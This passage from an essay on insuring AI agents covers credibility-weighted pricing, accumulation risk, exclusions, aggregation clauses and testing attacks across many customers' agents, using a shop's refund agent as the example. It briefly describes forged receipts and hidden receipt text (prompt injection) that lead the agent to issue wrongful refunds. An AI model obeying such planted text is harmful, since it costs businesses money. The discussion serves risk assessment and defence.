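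The choice between adjusting the price and refusing cover should depend on the possible loss. A discount is enough for a shop that could lose $10,000 a year through small refunds. For an agent that could send out a million customers' medical records, an insurer would do better to refuse cover until the business has removed the agent's access to them. A higher premium would not make that agent safe to insure if one loss could exceed decades of premiums.

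### Combining a few claims with many tests

As claims arrive, an underwriter can combine them with the forecast from testing. Actuaries do this with credibility weighting, in which the insurer's own claims count for more as it collects more of them. One version is

estimated claim rate = (k × forecast + number of claims) ÷ (k + policy-years)

A policy-year is one policy in force for one year, and k is the number of policy-years of experience the underwriter thinks the forecast is worth.

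Suppose tests and assumptions about attackers lead an insurer to expect claims from 2% of shops a year. It then insures 200 shops for a year and receives eight claims, a rate of 4%. If the underwriter sets k, the weight given to the forecast, at 300, the estimate is (300 × 0.02 + 8) ÷ 500, or 2.8%. If she trusts the forecast less and sets k at 100, the estimate is 3.3%. With only 20 shops, no claims and k at 300, the estimate would be about 1.9%, so a first year without claims from so few shops should hardly change the price.

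The underwriter chooses k by judgement. Nobody has yet shown how well agent tests predict claims, which is a reason to keep k low. But old claims also become less informative when shops change their models. If the underwriter thinks last year's experience is half as informative this year, she can count it as four claims in 100 policy-years. With k at 300, the estimate is then 2.5%.

An insurer can also use claims to set the average price and tests to adjust it for different shops. Claims already reflect how many thieves tried, how long the shop took to notice and how much it recovered, none of which a tester can measure. Tests can show differences between shops that don't appear in an average. Suppose claims and expenses from uninsured losses show that 200 shops lose an average of $4,000 a year. Half have a refund limit in their software, and tests suggest that the other half should lose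 three times as much. The insurer can then base its prices on expected losses of $2,000 for shops with the limit and $6,000 for shops without it. If that ratio is wrong, the insurer will charge some shops too much and others too little, but the total it collects will still be about right as long as the mix of customers stays the same.

Insurers have priced risks with little claims data before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were rating accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, partly because their engineers inspected the plants. However, a nuclear plant changes far more slowly than an AI agent, so an inspection of a plant stays useful for longer than a test of an agent.

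### Decisions that need less than a price

An underwriter can use a test without turning it into an exact premium. Several of her decisions need less information.

| Decision | What she needs to know | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the risk | That an unacceptable loss is possible and nobody has fixed the cause | A tester copied out every order history |
| Set a limit | Roughly how large losses could be | The policy pays no more than $100,000 a year |
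| Require a repair | That the weakness exists and is cheap to fix | The shop must add the missing date check |
| Give a discount | Which shop is safer, and at least how much safer | 25% off for a refund limit in software |
| Set the premium | The attack rate, success rate, cost per success and amount of ordinary error | $16,700 a year |

The underwriter needs the least precision when she requires a repair. If a date check costs $500 and would stop losses that could reach thousands of dollars, she doesn't need to know whether attackers succeed 0.5% or 5% of the time. For a discount, she can use the low end of a range. If the software limit reduces the shop's total expected loss by between 30% and 80%, a 25% discount is safe for the insurer.

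A $100,000 policy limit protects the insurer if it underestimates the worst case, because it won't have to pay more than that. But the shop has to bear any loss above the limit. A clean test doesn't justify a high limit on its own, since the red team may have missed the most damaging attack.

Insurers are already making distinctions that don't require an exact rate. Browne Jacobson says they are beginning to separate supervised agents from those that work with little or no intervention, and that businesses with weak governance may face restricted cover or higher premiums. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover and premiums may increasingly depend on permission controls and approval thresholds. A tester can confirm most of these controls by trying them.

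### When the losses arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 500 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is 500 × 1% × $1 million, or $5 million a year, whether the shops' losses are independent or all happen together. But the insurer could have to pay far more in a single year if they all happen together.

| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
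|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Typical year | About five claims | No claims |
| One year in a hundred | $11 million or more | $500 million |

An insurer with independent losses would need about $11 million to pay its claims in 99 years out of 100. An insurer with simultaneous losses would need $500 million to pay its claims in the bad year. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the first insurer has to add about $1,800 to each premium and the second has to add $80,000. The expected loss per shop is $10,000, so the accumulation term would be about 1.2 for the first insurer and 9 for the second. Few shops would pay the second insurer $90,000 a year for a policy that pays at most $1 million.

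Real portfolios fall between these cases. Suppose each shop has a 0.9% chance each year of a loss from its own mistakes, and a further 0.1% chance of a loss from a failure that hits all 500 at once. The expected loss is still $5 million, and only a tenth of it comes from the shared failure. But the insurer now has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $500 million loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers estimate the losses that would occur once in 100 or 250 years. In this example, both estimates would be around $11 million and would exclude the shared failure, so an insurer should also look at rarer scenarios.

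Several kinds of events could cause losses at many shops at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of business use, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. A bad model update might make hundreds of refund agents invent the same returns policy. One court ruling could also make every shop liable for its agent's promises, and no attack test would predict such a ruling.

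Some features of the market reduce the danger. Trout and colleagues note that model companies fix flaws quickly and maintain several types of model, and that most agent developers have backup models from another company. They consider accumulation risk currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow. Backups protect mainly against outages, and if the refund agent switches to one, the insurer may be covering a combination of agent and model that nobody has tested. Some attacks also work on models from several companies, so the shops' losses aren't fully independent even if the shops use different models.

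Structural controls can reduce accumulation as well as individual losses. If every shop caps its refunds at $10,000 a day and notices a problem within twelve hours, an attack could cost each one up to $20,000. An attack that worked on all 500 would then cost $10 million instead of $500 million. But the underwriter should check who supplies the caps, because if all 500 shops rely on the same payment software, a bug in it could remove every cap on the same day.

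The accumulation term also depends on the insurer's other customers. A shop whose agent uses GPT-5.6 Sol adds more risk to an insurer with 400 similar customers than to one with none. The two insurers could reasonably quote different premiums for the same shop and the same test results.

### Exclusions and aggregation clauses

Insurers currently manage accumulation mainly through exclusions and low limits, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". The biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by Hindustan Times) that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A $100,000 limit might be enough for a shop, though, and 500 such policies would expose the insurer to at most $50 million.

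An exclusion for failures of the underlying model could be even more effective. In the mixed example above, excluding the shared failure would reduce the expected loss only slightly, from $5 million to $4.5 million, but would eliminate the possibility of a $500 million year. The shops would give up a tenth of their expected claims in return for a much lower premium, which may be a good bargain if the wording excludes nothing else.

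The wording could easily remove more cover. If the refund agent obeys text hidden in a receipt, an insurer might argue that the model had a defect and refuse to pay, even though the shop bought the policy mainly to cover such attacks. Deciding whether the model or the shop's setup was at fault would require detailed logs. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's CEO, John Doyle, warning that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, but his concern is reasonable here. A narrower exclusion might apply only when the same model failure hits a stated number of businesses within a few days. The shop would then still be covered if it alone were attacked.

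An aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one. Suppose a thief sends a shop 500 forged receipts and gets a $200 refund for each, for a total of $100,000. The shop's policy has a deductible of $1,000 per loss, which the shop pays itself. If each refund is a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If all 500 count as one loss, it pays $99,000, or $50,000 if the policy has a limit of $50,000 per loss. Combining losses can help either side, depending on the deductible and the limit.

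Trout and colleagues recall a dispute over such clauses in which billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They point out that the usual tests of whether losses are related, such as how close they are in time and place, don't suit AI, and they suggest stating in the policy which shared factor makes losses count as one event. For the refund agent, a clause could combine all losses from the same planted text or the same mistake in the agent's instructions. Using "the same model" as the factor would be too broad, since it could combine a January theft with an unrelated data leak in June.

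A clause in the shop's policy limits what the insurer pays that shop. To limit its total losses when 500 shops claim at once, the insurer needs reinsurance. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay losses above $10 million from any one event, and one model failure causes 500 claims of $1 million. If the claims count as one event, the insurer can recover up to $490 million. If they count as 500 events, it recovers nothing. The insurer should therefore define an event the same way in its policies and its reinsurance contract. Otherwise, it could owe every shop for a shared failure that its reinsurer doesn't count as one event.

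Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers accumulation across policyholders. Since they relied on public materials, private reinsurance contracts may do so.

### Running one attack across the portfolio

Individual test results can't show how likely the shops are to fail together. Suppose an insurer tries the same 100 attacks on all 500 shops, and each shop's agent falls for exactly ten. In one portfolio, each attack works on a different mix of 50 shops. In another, ten of the attacks work on all 500 shops and the other 90 work on none. Every shop's report shows a 10% success rate in both cases, but a thief with one working attack could rob 50 shops in the first portfolio and all 500 in the second.

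An insurer can estimate the total loss from one attack by running it on sandbox copies of many customers' agents, with each customer's own controls switched on. It should test attacks that have worked elsewhere as well as new ones. Suppose a forged receipt persuades the agents at 300 of 500 shops to issue a refund, but payment software stops the refund at 270 of them. If the other 30 shops would each lose $20,000 before noticing, the attack would cost $600,000. Without the controls, all 300 would lose that much, and the attack would cost $6 million. The test gives the insurer an estimate of the loss if such an attack happens, but not of how likely one is.

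Testing every shop may be too expensive, so the insurer could start with 50 chosen at random. If three of them paid, the best estimate for all 500 would be 30, but anywhere from about 6 to 83 would be plausible. That range may be precise enough for the insurer to decide whether to buy more reinsurance. Once it has a repair, the insurer should tell all its customers about the weakness, including the 450 it didn't test.

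Tests in separate sandboxes can't reveal losses that arise when agents interact. For example, customers' own shopping agents might discover that a certain complaint always gets a refund and share this with one another. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people worldwide study such multi-agent failures full-time. A tester could at least put several customer agents in a sandbox with the refund agent and see whether wrong refunds become more common.

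The portfolio test is also useful before a model update. The insurer can run the same attacks and ordinary complaints on the old and new versions for a sample of shops. If more agents lose money with the new version, the insurer can ask its customers to switch in stages, so that the other 450 shops can stop the switch if the first 50 have a problem.
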